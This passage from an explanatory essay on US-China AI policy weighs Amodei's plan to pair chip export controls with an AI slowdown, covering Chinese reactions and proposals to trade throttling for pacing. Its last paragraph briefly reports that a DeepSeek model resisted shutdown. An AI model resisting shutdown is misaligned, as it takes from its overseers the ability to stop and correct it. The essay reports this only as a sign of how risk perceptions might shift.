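Reports differ on what the Commerce Ministry was answering. Stan reports that the ministry called the essay further proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony" in AI. The Associated Press links the ministry's criticism of the US to American accusations about distillation a few days earlier. In either case, China treated the slowdown and the chip controls as parts of one American policy.

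Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology analyst, told the state newspaper Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by seeking China's cooperation while openly trying to hold it back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked, from Beijing's perspective, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if the US restricts China's access to frontier compute.

### Whether controls and a slowdown fit together

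Amodei's plan offers hawks stricter controls and a rule that no slowdown may use up the American lead, while cooperation advocates get slower progress and an attempt at an agreement. The controls and the slowdown work well together if only American companies slow down. If controls cut China's speed to three quarters of normal, American companies could slow to three quarters as well without losing any of their lead.

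Export controls fit less well with a slowdown that China has to agree to. If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they give it no reason to accept limits, because it gets no more chips by agreeing than by refusing. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the US must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. In their subtitle, they propose trading throttling for pacing, which would make restrictions on China something the US could bargain with. Amodei, by contrast, wants the US to seek coordination "while also holding the line on export controls", which leaves it little to trade.

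Amodei has a reason to be wary of such a trade, since a country that has imported chips can keep using them after it breaks an agreement. Renting would be easier to reverse. In the 2025 interview he said that an American provider can instantly cut off a customer's access to rented chips, though the customer keeps any model it has already trained. The US could therefore offer Chinese companies rented compute for as long as they kept to agreed limits. Its November 2026 rule moved in the opposite direction, but as part of a deal the government could grant the licences it now requires.

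A very large US lead, which Americans might see as a safety margin, could also make China harder to deal with. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed the US was about to gain a lasting advantage. This is speculative. The controls have not stopped the two governments from discussing AI, but none of their published agreements limits the speed of AI development.

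China might still slow down for its own reasons. Smith thought in January 2025 that slowing down was hopeless, but later argued that China had to be made "properly scared" of AI too. Singer thinks China's position may well change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. DeepSeek's risk policy came soon after Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model resisted shutdown, which is a small sign of how that could happen.
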